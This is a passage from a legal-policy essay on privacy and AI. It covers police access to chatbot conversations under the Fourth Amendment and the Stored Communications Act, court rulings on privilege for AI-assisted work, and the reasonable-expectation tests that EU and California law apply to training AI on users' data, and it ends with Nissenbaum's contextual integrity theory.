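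Meta took a different approach in May 2026, when it launched a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its AI inside hardware designed so that the company cannot read them. Christakis observes that a company that cannot read conversations cannot easily hand them over, but also cannot step in when a user is planning to hurt someone.

### A medical and legal worry

Suppose a woman takes a sedative for panic attacks. One evening she scrapes a parked car and drives away. Later she asks a chatbot whether the drug could have slowed her reactions and whether she has to report the accident. The chatbot describes the side effects, explains the law and suggests that she see a lawyer. A witness identifies her car, and a police officer without a warrant asks the company that runs the chatbot for her conversations from that night.

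If a court simply applied the third-party doctrine from *Miller* and *Smith*, a chatbot user claiming a reasonable expectation of privacy in her question would lose. She gave the text to the company voluntarily, and the company kept it in the ordinary course of business. It would not matter that she only wanted an answer, or that no employee saw her question. Blackmun's reasoning in *Smith* made no distinction between a machine and a human operator, so under it a chatbot would be equivalent to an employee who reads the question and replies.

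However, the pen register in *Smith* recorded only the numbers dialled, and courts usually protect the contents of communications more strongly. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained thousands of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them. It distinguished *Miller* partly because the bank had received its customer's information for its own use, while the email provider had only carried messages to other people.

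That distinction creates a difficulty for chatbot users. The government can argue that the woman's question had reached its destination, much as a cheque reaches a bank, because the company's own system answered it. She can reply that she was using a tool, like someone who drafts a letter in an online word processor, and that nobody at the company needed to know what she wrote. Her reply is more convincing if the company's staff rarely review conversations.

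*Carpenter*'s first ground, how much the records reveal, clearly favours her. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of privacy lawyers thought chat histories might be more sensitive than phone location records because they contain a person's innermost thoughts. Investigators want chat histories because they can show motive and state of mind. The woman's one conversation reveals her medical condition and suggests that she knew about the collision. After *Chatrie*, the government would struggle to argue that a single evening is too short to count.

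The second ground, lack of choice, is weaker. The panel argued that chatbots are becoming indispensable, as phones already are. But a February 2026 court opinion cited an estimate that more than half of American households had adopted AI in some form, while nearly everyone owns a phone. The woman could have telephoned a pharmacist or a lawyer instead. This part of her case should get stronger as AI processing spreads and chatbots become harder to avoid at work, at school and in dealing with public services.

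A third argument comes from *Chatrie*, where the Supreme Court majority referred to material that a user "reasonably views as his own". A chat history fits that description well, since the woman can reopen, continue and delete it like a journal. The company's model wrote half of it, but its replies repeat and respond to her private facts, so protecting only her half would achieve little. The majority also described data as "not truly shared" when the user does not want a third party to see or use it. That description fits her less well, because she did want the company's system to use her words. But Chatrie presumably wanted Google's software to use his location too, and in both cases letting software process information is different from wanting people to read it.

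Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, because it concerned location, and recommend combining it with *Warshak*, which protects content. Kagan's reasoning about ordinary phone use would help someone who typed a chatbot question on a phone, but there is no good reason to protect that person less for using a laptop. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for everything people share through smartphone apps, but the majority did not say.

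State courts disagree about how far privacy law protects search engine queries, the nearest comparison to chatbot conversations. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court recognized a privacy interest in Google search history under the state constitution. It also held that judges must examine warrants for such records with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching involves free expression. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected search records, as Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, has noted. *Kurtz* is less persuasive because it came before *Chatrie*.

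A federal court would probably require police to get a warrant for the woman's conversation. But that would not keep it secret, because a witness who saw her car hit another might well give them probable cause.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may already require a warrant for chatbot conversations, regardless of whether the user expected privacy. The Act regulates two kinds of provider: electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Both generally have to keep the contents of communications confidential, with exceptions that include emergencies. What officials need to compel disclosure ranges from a subpoena for basic account details to a warrant for recent messages.

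The Act's rules on older content are outdated. The text allows officials to use a subpoena or court order instead of a warrant to obtain messages stored for more than 180 days. According to Lawfare, nobody in 1986 relied on a provider's server for safekeeping, since the provider would almost certainly delete what users left there. People now keep years of correspondence online. In *Warshak*, the court held the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it lets officials obtain emails without a warrant.

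Whether the Act covers chatbots at all is disputed, for three reasons:

- **One party is a machine.** A "communication" might seem to need two people. Pfefferkorn answers that for more than 20 years courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication, although a computer is at the other end. She thinks the model's replies count as contents too.
- **The definitions are old.** The lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel thought that many chatbot companies probably fit both categories of provider. They conceded that a judge could read the outdated definitions differently.
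- **Companies use the conversations themselves.** In a 2024 murder case, the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. The case went to the California Supreme Court, where EFF urged the judges to reverse the ruling.

Under the California reasoning, a chatbot company that trains on conversations by default might lose its status under the Act, because it uses customers' text for its own purposes. A company could then change its users' legal position by changing its business model. Once a company lost that status, the Act's ban on voluntary disclosure would no longer apply, and police might not need even a subpoena if the company chose to cooperate.

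Congress could settle much of this. Pell and Salgado's *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) proposes replacing the Act's varying rules with a single warrant rule for all content. In June 2026, members of both parties reintroduced the Email Privacy Act, which would require a warrant for old emails (*Bipartisan Bill Would Protect Archived Emails from Warrantless Searches*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Removing the age limit on warrant protection would help chatbot users only if courts agree that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot companies. That Act also does not require courts to exclude evidence that officials obtain in breach of it, so defendants usually need the Fourth Amendment as well.

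### Finding a user by a prompt

In 2025, federal agents used a ChatGPT conversation to try to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites carrying child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of the exchanges, which were unrelated to the crime. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In September, agents obtained a warrant that ordered OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt in April and received particular replies.

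OpenAI responded to the warrant with a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considered the warrant suitably narrow because only one account was likely to match the prompts and the long replies. The suspect had also himself disclosed the text to the agent, so he could not claim it was secret. Pfefferkorn contrasted this warrant with one for everyone who had searched Google for a street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

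If OpenAI can find one account this way, it can presumably find thousands. Suppose no witness had come forward in the example of the damaged car. Police might ask OpenAI to identify every local user who had typed questions that night about sedatives and leaving the scene of an accident. The list could include worried patients, a law student and a novelist. Such a request would raise the same objection that Chatrie's lawyers made to the first step of the geofence warrant.

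OpenAI's published policy offers some protection by requiring requests for user data to "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned. The company reported only 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, when it already had hundreds of millions of users. But geofence warrants were also rare at first, and they multiplied within a few years.

Warrants for a known suspect's conversations are becoming more common. Pfefferkorn reported in 2026 that the FBI had used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts. In June 2026, a securities fraud defendant named Kim asked a federal judge in Manhattan to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that it would expose discussions with his lawyer. Inner City Press (2026) reported that Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she then refused to quash the warrant but allowed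 Kim to claim privilege over particular items later. The government had a warrant in all these cases, so the courts did not have to decide whether it needed one.

### Heppner, Warner and proposals for an AI privilege

Two rulings on 10 February 2026 often come up in debates about chatbot privacy, though they concerned attorney-client privilege and the work product doctrine rather than the Fourth Amendment. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material that people prepare for litigation, but courts differ on whether a lawyer must be involved.

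Judge Jed Rakoff issued the first ruling, in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later gave to his lawyers. FBI agents searching his home with a warrant seized about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges.

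Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, since Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. Rakoff also thought Heppner had no "reasonable expectation of confidentiality" in the conversations, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and might disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". The work product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents.

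In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's AI-assisted material as work product. The table draws on the comparison in AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*.

| | Heppner | Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal fraud | Civil employment dispute |
| Who used the chatbot | A defendant with lawyers, acting without their direction | A litigant acting as their own lawyer |
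| Attorney-client privilege | Denied | Not extended |
| Work product protection | Denied | Granted |
| View of the chatbot | A third party that received the information | One of several "tools, not persons" |

The litigants' positions explain much of the difference, because someone without a lawyer has to prepare the case alone. But the judges also disagreed about what a chatbot is. If it is a tool, typing into it discloses nothing to anyone. In March, a magistrate judge in Colorado took a view similar to the Michigan judge's. In June, a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a civil suit because the records were work product (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026).

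A communication that is not privileged can still have Fourth Amendment protection. A letter to a friend is not privileged, for example, but police generally need a warrant to open it in the mail. Privilege can keep evidence out of court even when police have a valid warrant, so judges define it narrowly. Rakoff's phrase "reasonable expectation of confidentiality" sounds so much like the *Katz* test that lawyers may mistakenly treat his reading of a privacy policy as deciding both privilege and Fourth Amendment protection.

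The New York City Bar Association thought the policy should not have carried so much weight, even on the question of privilege. Email and cloud storage companies reserve similar rights, and lawyers use their services without giving up confidentiality. Almost any honest company has to say that it will obey court orders, since a contract cannot exempt it from them. The Association acknowledged, however, that AI services differ from email because they are designed to engage with the substance of what users write.

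Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for something like an "AI privilege" that would protect these conversations as the law protects those with a doctor or lawyer. Rakoff quoted an article opposing the idea by the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that recognized privileges rest on "a trusting human relationship" with someone who owes professional duties and can face discipline. The objection is sound against a general privilege, which would let the woman in the example keep her questions from a court even if police had good reason to think they proved her guilt. A general privilege would also be hard to reconcile with companies reviewing conversations and reporting some to the police. A narrower rule could protect people who use a chatbot to prepare their own case, which is close to what the Michigan judge allowed.

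### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

People who never face an investigation can also lose control of their conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to examine ChatGPT's output. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including conversations that users had deleted or marked as temporary, although those users were not parties to the case. The court later scaled the order back, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved.

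OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. In October, OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample on 7 November. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Christakis, the publishers' demand had grown to 108 million conversations within three months.

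Stein reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest in their chats than people have in wiretapped phone calls, because the users had voluntarily disclosed the contents to a company that kept them in the ordinary course of business. This makes some sense, since a wiretap secretly captures a conversation, while OpenAI already held these logs lawfully. Removing names also reduces the harm to privacy, although a detailed account of an illness or a divorce may still identify the user.

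Stein's reasoning came close to that of *Miller*, although his case was a civil dispute between companies. Six weeks later, Rakoff quoted it in *Heppner* to support denying confidentiality. Within two rulings, an assumption about bank customers in 1976 had become a general statement about chatbot users, and neither judge examined what those users expect. *Chatrie* has since rejected the inference that people lose privacy in their data because a company stores it, at least for phone location. It does not govern civil discovery, so Stein's order still stands, but it gives judges a reason not to extend his remark to police requests.

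### Whether a company can edit what users expect

Suppose the company in the example first promises to delete conversations after 30 days and never to read them. Two years later, it keeps them for five years and trains on them unless users opt out. Two years after that, it reserves the right to share them with business partners and public authorities. If the terms define what users can expect, the woman's protection falls with each change, even though she types the same sort of question and may never have read any version. The company would have lowered her protection without any change in public opinion.

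In *Heppner*, a judge reasoned this way about confidentiality. *Chatrie* is a strong argument against extending that reasoning to the Fourth Amendment, because the majority found a search despite the warning in Google's terms on which Alito relied. The Supreme Court's earlier decision in *Byrd v. United States* (2018) also supports this view. It held that someone driving a rental car with the renter's permission could expect privacy in it even though the rental agreement did not list him as a driver. It would be odd if a private contract, which sets out what the parties owe each other, also determined what the police may do.

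Lower courts have begun to apply this to online services. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected the argument that Google's terms had ended a user's expectation of privacy in a file he had emailed to his own account. The terms said that Google might review content to see if it was illegal. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr welcomed the result but noted that the court had worded it somewhat narrowly. He thinks terms of service should have no effect on Fourth Amendment rights.

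In *Warshak* (2010), the court suggested that a provider's stated intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" emails might defeat a user's expectation of privacy. AI companies that scan every conversation for danger fit that description more closely than an email provider did in 2010. A good counterargument is that users can accept this scanning and still expect privacy from the police, just as hotel guests do when they let cleaners into their rooms. That argument is weaker if the company's reviewers look for evidence of crime and regularly pass it on.

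Gorsuch's approach would give the terms more influence. In *Chatrie*, he treated the location records as property partly because Google's agreement called them "your" information and let users edit, export and delete them. A chatbot company would therefore strengthen its users' claim by offering the same controls and weaken it by removing them.

Companies' own defences in court could also be used against their customers. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a user's privacy suit, arguing that she had accepted terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). That argument concerns OpenAI's liability to her, but a prosecutor could quote it to argue that ChatGPT users have agreed to disclosure, even though OpenAI's policy requires police to bring a warrant.

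## Reusing personal data to train AI: the European and Californian tests

The cases so far concern what the police may learn. European and Californian law also applies reasonable expectations to companies, and AI training is a difficult case. Suppose someone uploads a photo in 2019 for friends to see, and six years later the company hosting it wants to train an image model on it. Neither set of rules forbids this outright, but under both, whether it is allowed depends partly on what the person could reasonably expect.

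### Legitimate interests and Recital 47

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing personal data without a legal ground. One ground is consent. Another is legitimate interests (Article 6(1)(f)), which lets a company process data without consent after weighing the interests of the people concerned. AI developers often rely on this ground because they could hardly ask everyone whose words or pictures appear in a training set for consent.

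The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied this ground to AI in Opinion 28/2024. According to EDPB (2024), a company has to pass three steps:

1. It must have a legitimate interest, which means one that is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary. A developer that could achieve the same purpose with a model that uses no personal data fails this step.
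3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

Expectations matter at the third step. Article 6(1)(f) doesn't mention them, but they appear in Recital 47, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles. Under the recital, a company must consider whether a person "can reasonably expect at the time and in the context of the collection" that it may process the data for that purpose. If people do not reasonably expect further processing, their interests could override the company's.

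Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, reasonable expectations are judged at the time the data is collected, so habits that people acquire later cannot change what it was reasonable to expect when they posted something. But the protection is weaker because the recital provides only that people's interests "could" override the company's when they do not reasonably expect further processing. Expectations are one consideration among several, so a company can surprise people and still win the balancing test.

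The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied the standard strictly in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to process their data for personalized advertising without their consent. Targeted advertising had funded Facebook for more than a decade, and many users must have known it, so the judges were evidently asking what users were entitled to expect (the normative reading) rather than what they would predict. They also doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing on such a scale, particularly where the user was a child.

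### Whether a privacy notice can create an expectation

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies, requested Opinion 28/2024. In it, the European Data Protection Board said that people's reasonable expectations play a "key role" in the balancing test, partly because people find it hard to understand what an AI model might do with their data.

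On notices, the board's answer was that they are relevant but not enough. If a company fails to tell people about a use, that can help show they did not expect it. But a company that has met all the GDPR's information requirements has not thereby shown that people did expect it, and a line about AI training in a privacy policy doesn't settle the matter either. Regulators should also consider:

- whether the data was public, and whether people even know it is online
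- what relationship, if any, they have with the company
- the nature of the service and the privacy settings it offered
- how else the model might be used.

The board also accepted that a company in direct contact with its users can easily inform them, and that this may influence what they expect. It didn't say how much more than a notice a company needs.

The board had already addressed industry habits in October 2024, when it published *Guidelines 1/2024* (EDPB, 2024) on legitimate interests for consultation. It wrote that even if companies in a sector commonly process certain data, it does not necessarily follow that people can reasonably expect this. The German consumer federation vzbv (2024) welcomed the point in its comments. It is the most direct protection in either the European or the Californian texts against expectations drifting with industry practice.

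The separation is incomplete, however, because the EDPB also told companies to consider how much the "average" person is likely to know about the processing, and that knowledge grows as a practice spreads. In one of its examples, people might expect security cameras in a bank but not in a sauna. Presumably they expect them in banks because banks have long had them. A footnote adds that contract terms may also affect expectations.

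### Meta's plan to train on public posts

Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts tested these principles. The company wanted to build an AI assistant suited to European languages and customs.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Meta informs the DPC of its plan |
| 10 June 2024 | Meta tells users that training will start on 26 June |
| Mid-June 2024 | Meta postpones the plan after objections from the DPC and consumer groups |
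| 17 December 2024 | The European Data Protection Board adopts Opinion 28/2024 |
| 14 April 2025 | Meta announces a new start date |
| 23 May 2025 | A court in Cologne refuses to stop the training |
| 27 May 2025 | Training starts |

Meta's plan covered posts, comments, photos and videos that adults had made public since opening their accounts. Meta notified users in its apps and by email. They had about six weeks to object before training began, and they could also keep material out by making it private. Opinion 28/2024 had recommended a similar unconditional opt-out before processing starts. Such an opt-out goes further than the GDPR's ordinary right to object, which requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation.

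Regulators disagreed about whether this was enough. The DPC reviewed Meta's revised plan, collected comments from other European regulators and made recommendations, but did not prohibit the training. It asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), citing press reports, wrote that Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, had opened urgent proceedings to keep Meta from training on Germans' data for at least another three months.

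### What the Cologne court thought users could expect

A German consumer organization, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta. The case concerned public posts but not users' conversations with Meta's AI. The judges ruled on 23 May 2025, the day after the hearing. Because the proceedings were urgent, they examined the law and evidence only in summary.

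The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that training on users' posts was necessary. The consumer organization had suggested using anonymized or synthetic data instead, or only the data from people's conversations with the AI. They did not think any of these alternatives would work as well, especially for adapting the model to regional customs.

The judges then asked what users could have expected. One of Meta's main arguments was that AI developers routinely collect training data from the web, and it submitted press releases from large AI companies to show this. The judges replied that an industry's habits, which might themselves be abusive, do not shape people's legitimate expectations. They added that for a long time much of the public had not known what artificial intelligence was or that it needed large amounts of training data. After ChatGPT appeared in November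 2022, people might have had to expect AI developers to collect material from public websites. But social networks, including Meta's, often guard against such collection, so users had good reason to think that posts in their accounts were different. Training a new model also went far beyond the general product improvements that users might expect.

For posts made from 26 June 2024, the court reached the opposite conclusion. Meta had announced on 10 June that it would start using posts on that date. It later withdrew the plan, but the judges thought its basic intention was clear by 26 June. Fuchs told the court that he would date the expectation from 27 May 2025, when training was actually due to begin. He also said that users have much less reason to expect a separate model that anyone can use than AI that improves an existing service.

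Oddly, this choice of date meant the announcement that led regulators to object, and Meta to suspend its plan, helped to legitimize the training a year later. Everything users posted during the eleven months between the two dates counted as material they should have expected Meta to use. On this reasoning, a company could announce an unpopular practice, withdraw it and later argue that users should have expected it.

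The judges' reasoning also fits awkwardly with Opinion 28/2024. They cited factors from the Opinion that favour Meta, such as whether the data was public and whether users gave it directly to the company, but these applied equally before June 2024. Only the notice changed then, and the board had said that notice was not sufficient in itself. A better reading may be that a specific, widely reported announcement counts for more than a line in a privacy policy. If so, the judges should have explained why a withdrawn announcement still qualified.

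The judges found that users who had posted before June 2024 could not have expected the training, but they still let Meta use those posts. Those users could object or make their posts private, which the judges considered an effective and reasonable remedy. In Meta's favour, the judges also counted its need for large amounts of data and the EU's declared aim of becoming a world leader in trustworthy AI. They reasoned that training would not normally expose people to new social or professional harm because anyone could already read the posts.

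That reasoning is weakest for people who appear in someone else's post. Only the account holder could object, and schools, nurseries and companies could not object for their accounts. A child in a nursery's public photo is in much the same position as a passer-by recorded by a stranger's smart glasses. The judges acknowledged the problem but relied on Meta's other safeguards, such as removing some identifying details, and on the low probability that a model would reproduce information about one person.

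Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not refer to expectations, prohibits processing sensitive data, such as health information, unless an exception applies. One exception covers what people have clearly made public about themselves, but not what others post about them. The judges accepted that Meta's training set would include such posts, but held that when a company does not set out to collect sensitive data, the prohibition applies only once the person concerned asks for removal. They reasoned that EU legislators who wanted Europe to lead in AI could not have intended to make training impossible. The judges thus narrowed a fixed rule to allow AI training, without any change in what the public expected.

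The law firm Freshfields (2025) called the decision convincing. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, the ruling is final, though either side could still bring full proceedings. The Cologne judges said they might then have to refer the question about sensitive data to the Court of Justice.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may soon settle part of the dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) described its purpose as cutting compliance costs for businesses. The part that postponed AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR changes have not yet become law.

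The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their text contains a new article stating that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many AI developers already do so, but lawyers have disputed whether they may. The governments also decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

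Critics say the new article gives AI companies too much. The Austrian campaign group noyb called it "digital expropriation". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, wrote that the governments' position would often make data easier to use at the expense of data protection. The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027, and then negotiate with the governments and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported that the political groups in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

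The Commission's original draft kept the balancing test, so expectations would still count. But the proposed article could change those expectations. Once the GDPR names AI development as something companies may do without consent, a company can argue that everyone should expect it. Powell made a similar argument from the Bank Secrecy Act in *Miller*, and Davis gave some weight to a Virginia statute in the Norfolk camera case. As a safeguard against this, the draft also included an unconditional right to object. That right would not depend on expectations, so someone who joined a social network in 2035 could use it as easily as someone who joined in 2010.

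### California's five factors

California regulates the same question in more detail. The California Consumer Privacy Act allows a business to use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to a permitted purpose. The California Privacy Protection Agency said its proposed regulations under the Act would keep those purposes consistent with consumers' expectations (CPPA 2022). Section 7002 of the current regulations, in effect since 1 January 2026, lists five factors for deciding what a consumer reasonably expects (CPPA 2026).

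Suppose a customer signed up in 2021 with a company that stores family photos. In 2026, the company wants to train an AI model on its customers' pictures. The table applies each factor to her case.

| Factor | The regulation's example | The photo customer |
|---|---|---|
| Her relationship with the business | Users of a flashlight app would not expect it to collect their location | She signed up for storage, not to help build AI |
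| The type, nature and amount of information | People who unlock a phone with a fingerprint expect no other use of it | The company holds thousands of pictures, many of children and friends |
| The source of the information and how the business collects it | People may not expect a business to use information from one product for another | She uploaded the pictures herself to keep them safe |
| How specific, explicit, prominent and clear the disclosures were | People asked for a phone number to verify their identity do not expect marketing | The company did not mention AI training in 2021 |
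| How apparent the involvement of other companies is | Shoppers expect a retailer to give their address to a delivery firm | She would not know about a contractor hired to label pictures |

All five factors suggest that she did not expect AI training. The company can still argue that training is compatible with the context in which it collected the photos. That depends on her expectations at the time of collection, the new purpose and the strength of the link between them. In a similar example, the regulation describes only a weak link between a person's expectation that a cloud storage company will store their files and the development of an unrelated facial recognition service. Repairing a fault in the requested service has a strong link to the person's expectations.

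Most AI training falls between these two examples. If the company already lets customers search their albums for "beach" or "birthday", training a model to make that search more accurate is fairly close to what they signed up for. Training an image generator to sell to the public is much closer to the facial recognition example. The company could also rely on the Act's list of business purposes, which is relevant under section 7002 and includes internal research and improving a service. But a listed purpose must still be linked to what the customer expected.

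If the new use fails the test, the company needs the customer's consent. It cannot get that consent by making her accept AI training or lose her storage. Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent* reproduces the rule that a business should offer a separate choice about incompatible uses. A new notice alone is not enough, because section 7002 requires any additional use to meet the same conditions. Even with consent, the company may use only as much information as is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

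California has begun to enforce these purpose limits. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline, in a case about advertising rather than AI. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Healthline had sent advertisers the titles of articles that could reveal a reader's diagnosis, a use of their data that readers would not expect.

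The closest real case to the photo example arose under federal law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a California company with a photo storage app. The commission alleged that Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. It also alleged that the company had misled customers about when it used face recognition and whether it deleted their photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the resulting models. But the case was about deception, so it would have been much weaker if the company had told customers the truth.

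Customers may also struggle to prove how a company used their pictures. In an Illinois lawsuit over facial data and AI training, Meta has argued that the plaintiffs cannot show it used their specific photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. That case relies on the state's biometric privacy law, not a reasonable-expectation standard.

### Users who join after AI training is common

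Both tests protect a customer who signed up in 2021 better than one who signs up today. The main differences between the tests affect how much a shift in people's expectations would matter.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| When the law assesses expectations | When the company collects the data | When the company collects the data, if it later wants to use it for another purpose |
| Common practice in the industry | Not enough by itself, according to the EDPB | Not among the five factors |
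| Disclosure by the company | Relevant but not sufficient | One of the five factors |
| If people do not expect the use | The company may still win the balancing test | The company needs consent or must show compatibility |

Assessing expectations at the time of collection prevents a company from judging old data by what people have since become used to. But expectations can still change from one group of users to the next. Suppose a social network has ten years of posts when it announces AI training, and people keep posting at the same rate. A year later, about 9 percent of its posts date from after the announcement. Ten years later, half do. If the announcement leads people to expect AI training, the protected share of posts shrinks every year, even though the law hasn't changed and old posts keep their protection.

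In the EU, the Cologne ruling suggests that later users would be held to this expectation. The judges said that people who posted from 26 June 2024 reasonably had to expect AI training, and they did not exempt anyone who joined after that date. Their refusal to consider industry habits protects users less than it appears to, because Meta can still rely on its own announcement. If every social network makes a similar announcement, each can create the expectation for its own users. LinkedIn has already followed Meta, telling the Irish regulator, the DPC, in March 2025 that it would train AI on European members' data from that November. The DPC (2025) identified risks and made recommendations, much as it had with Meta.

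A court could stop this by following *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* more closely. If years of targeted advertising did not create a reasonable expectation of it, years of AI training need not do so either. The European Data Protection Board's warning about common practice supports the same conclusion, and Fuchs's distinction would add a limit based on what the model is for. Someone who joined a social network in 2027 could then expect it to use AI to sort their feed, but not to use their data to train a general model for everyone else. None of these arguments depends on how well people know the practice.

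California's regulation gives companies less room in one respect, because it says that expectations "shall be based on" the five factors, which don't include industry practice. A new photo service could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors train on customers' pictures. But it could state prominently and clearly on its sign-up page that it stores photos and uses them to train AI. It could then argue that training was a purpose of collection from the start, so it did not need to show compatibility with an earlier purpose. The disclosure would count against a customer who joined in 2027 under one factor that did not count against the customer who joined in 2021.

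The other four factors would be much the same for both customers, because they concern the service, the pictures and how the company collects them, none of which changes when AI training becomes common. Section 7002 does not say how much weight each factor has, so a strong disclosure could outweigh the rest. A company that advertised itself as a place to contribute photos for AI research would have a good argument that its disclosure should. For an ordinary storage service, the regulation's examples suggest that customers expect the company to use their information for the service they asked for.

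A change in what people expect would also have a larger effect in California than in the EU. Under the GDPR, Meta won even for posts by people who could not have expected the training, so a change in expectations would only have made its case easier. In California, an unexpected and incompatible use requires consent. If regulators came to accept that customers expect AI training, companies would no longer need consent for it.

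Companies respond that people can object to the use of their data. Meta's opt-out protects users who know about it, regardless of what they could reasonably expect under the law. But they must act to keep their data out, whereas a consent requirement leaves it out until they agree. The option to object may also become less reliable. Cole reported in October 2026, in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, that Meta had new terms on using people's data for AI, and that users in the EU and UK could object to certain uses "for now".

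## Contextual integrity: judging a flow of information by its setting

The European and Californian tests start from what people expected when a company collected their data, whereas the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum starts from the setting the information came from. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that people have privacy when information about them moves in ways that suit that setting. She developed this theory, contextual integrity, in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), and many scholars of law and computer science now use it.

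On this view, privacy is different from secrecy. A doctor can tell a specialist about a patient's illness without reducing the patient's privacy, even though one more person knows. Telling the patient's employer would violate that privacy, because doctors aren't supposed to share medical information with employers.

### The five parts of a flow

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of personal information by five parameters:

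- the subject, or the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the condition of transmission, which she calls the transmission principle, such as consent, confidence, sale or a judge's warrant.

Leaving out one parameter can hide what has changed. Defenders of street cameras often point out that any passer-by could see the same things. Nissenbaum replies that a condition has changed, because people on the street can no longer see who is watching them. Burger overlooked a similar difference in *Ciraolo* when he compared police in a plane with ordinary passengers. The third-party doctrine likewise makes no distinction between recipients.

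Each setting has its own norms about these flows. Friends do not pass on the details of someone's troubled marriage, but landlords expect tenants to disclose their finances. Nissenbaum presumes that a new practice violates privacy if it breaks an established norm, because she takes such norms to be settled compromises between many people's interests and the aims of the setting.

If the analysis stopped there, it would rule out every useful new practice. Nissenbaum (2013) wrote on a lecture slide, "This is a terribly conservative theory!" She therefore adds an evaluation that can overturn the presumption. This evaluation covers who gains and who loses, then ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally the purposes and values of the setting.

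Nissenbaum's main example of a setting's purposes is medicine. Patients have an interest in keeping their records from employers, but employers have an interest in hiring healthy staff, and weighing these interests against each other may not resolve the conflict. She points out that patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's, so confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine itself. She thinks the same reasoning may justify telling health officials about a patient's infectious disease, whatever the patient prefers.

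### An AI scribe in the consulting room

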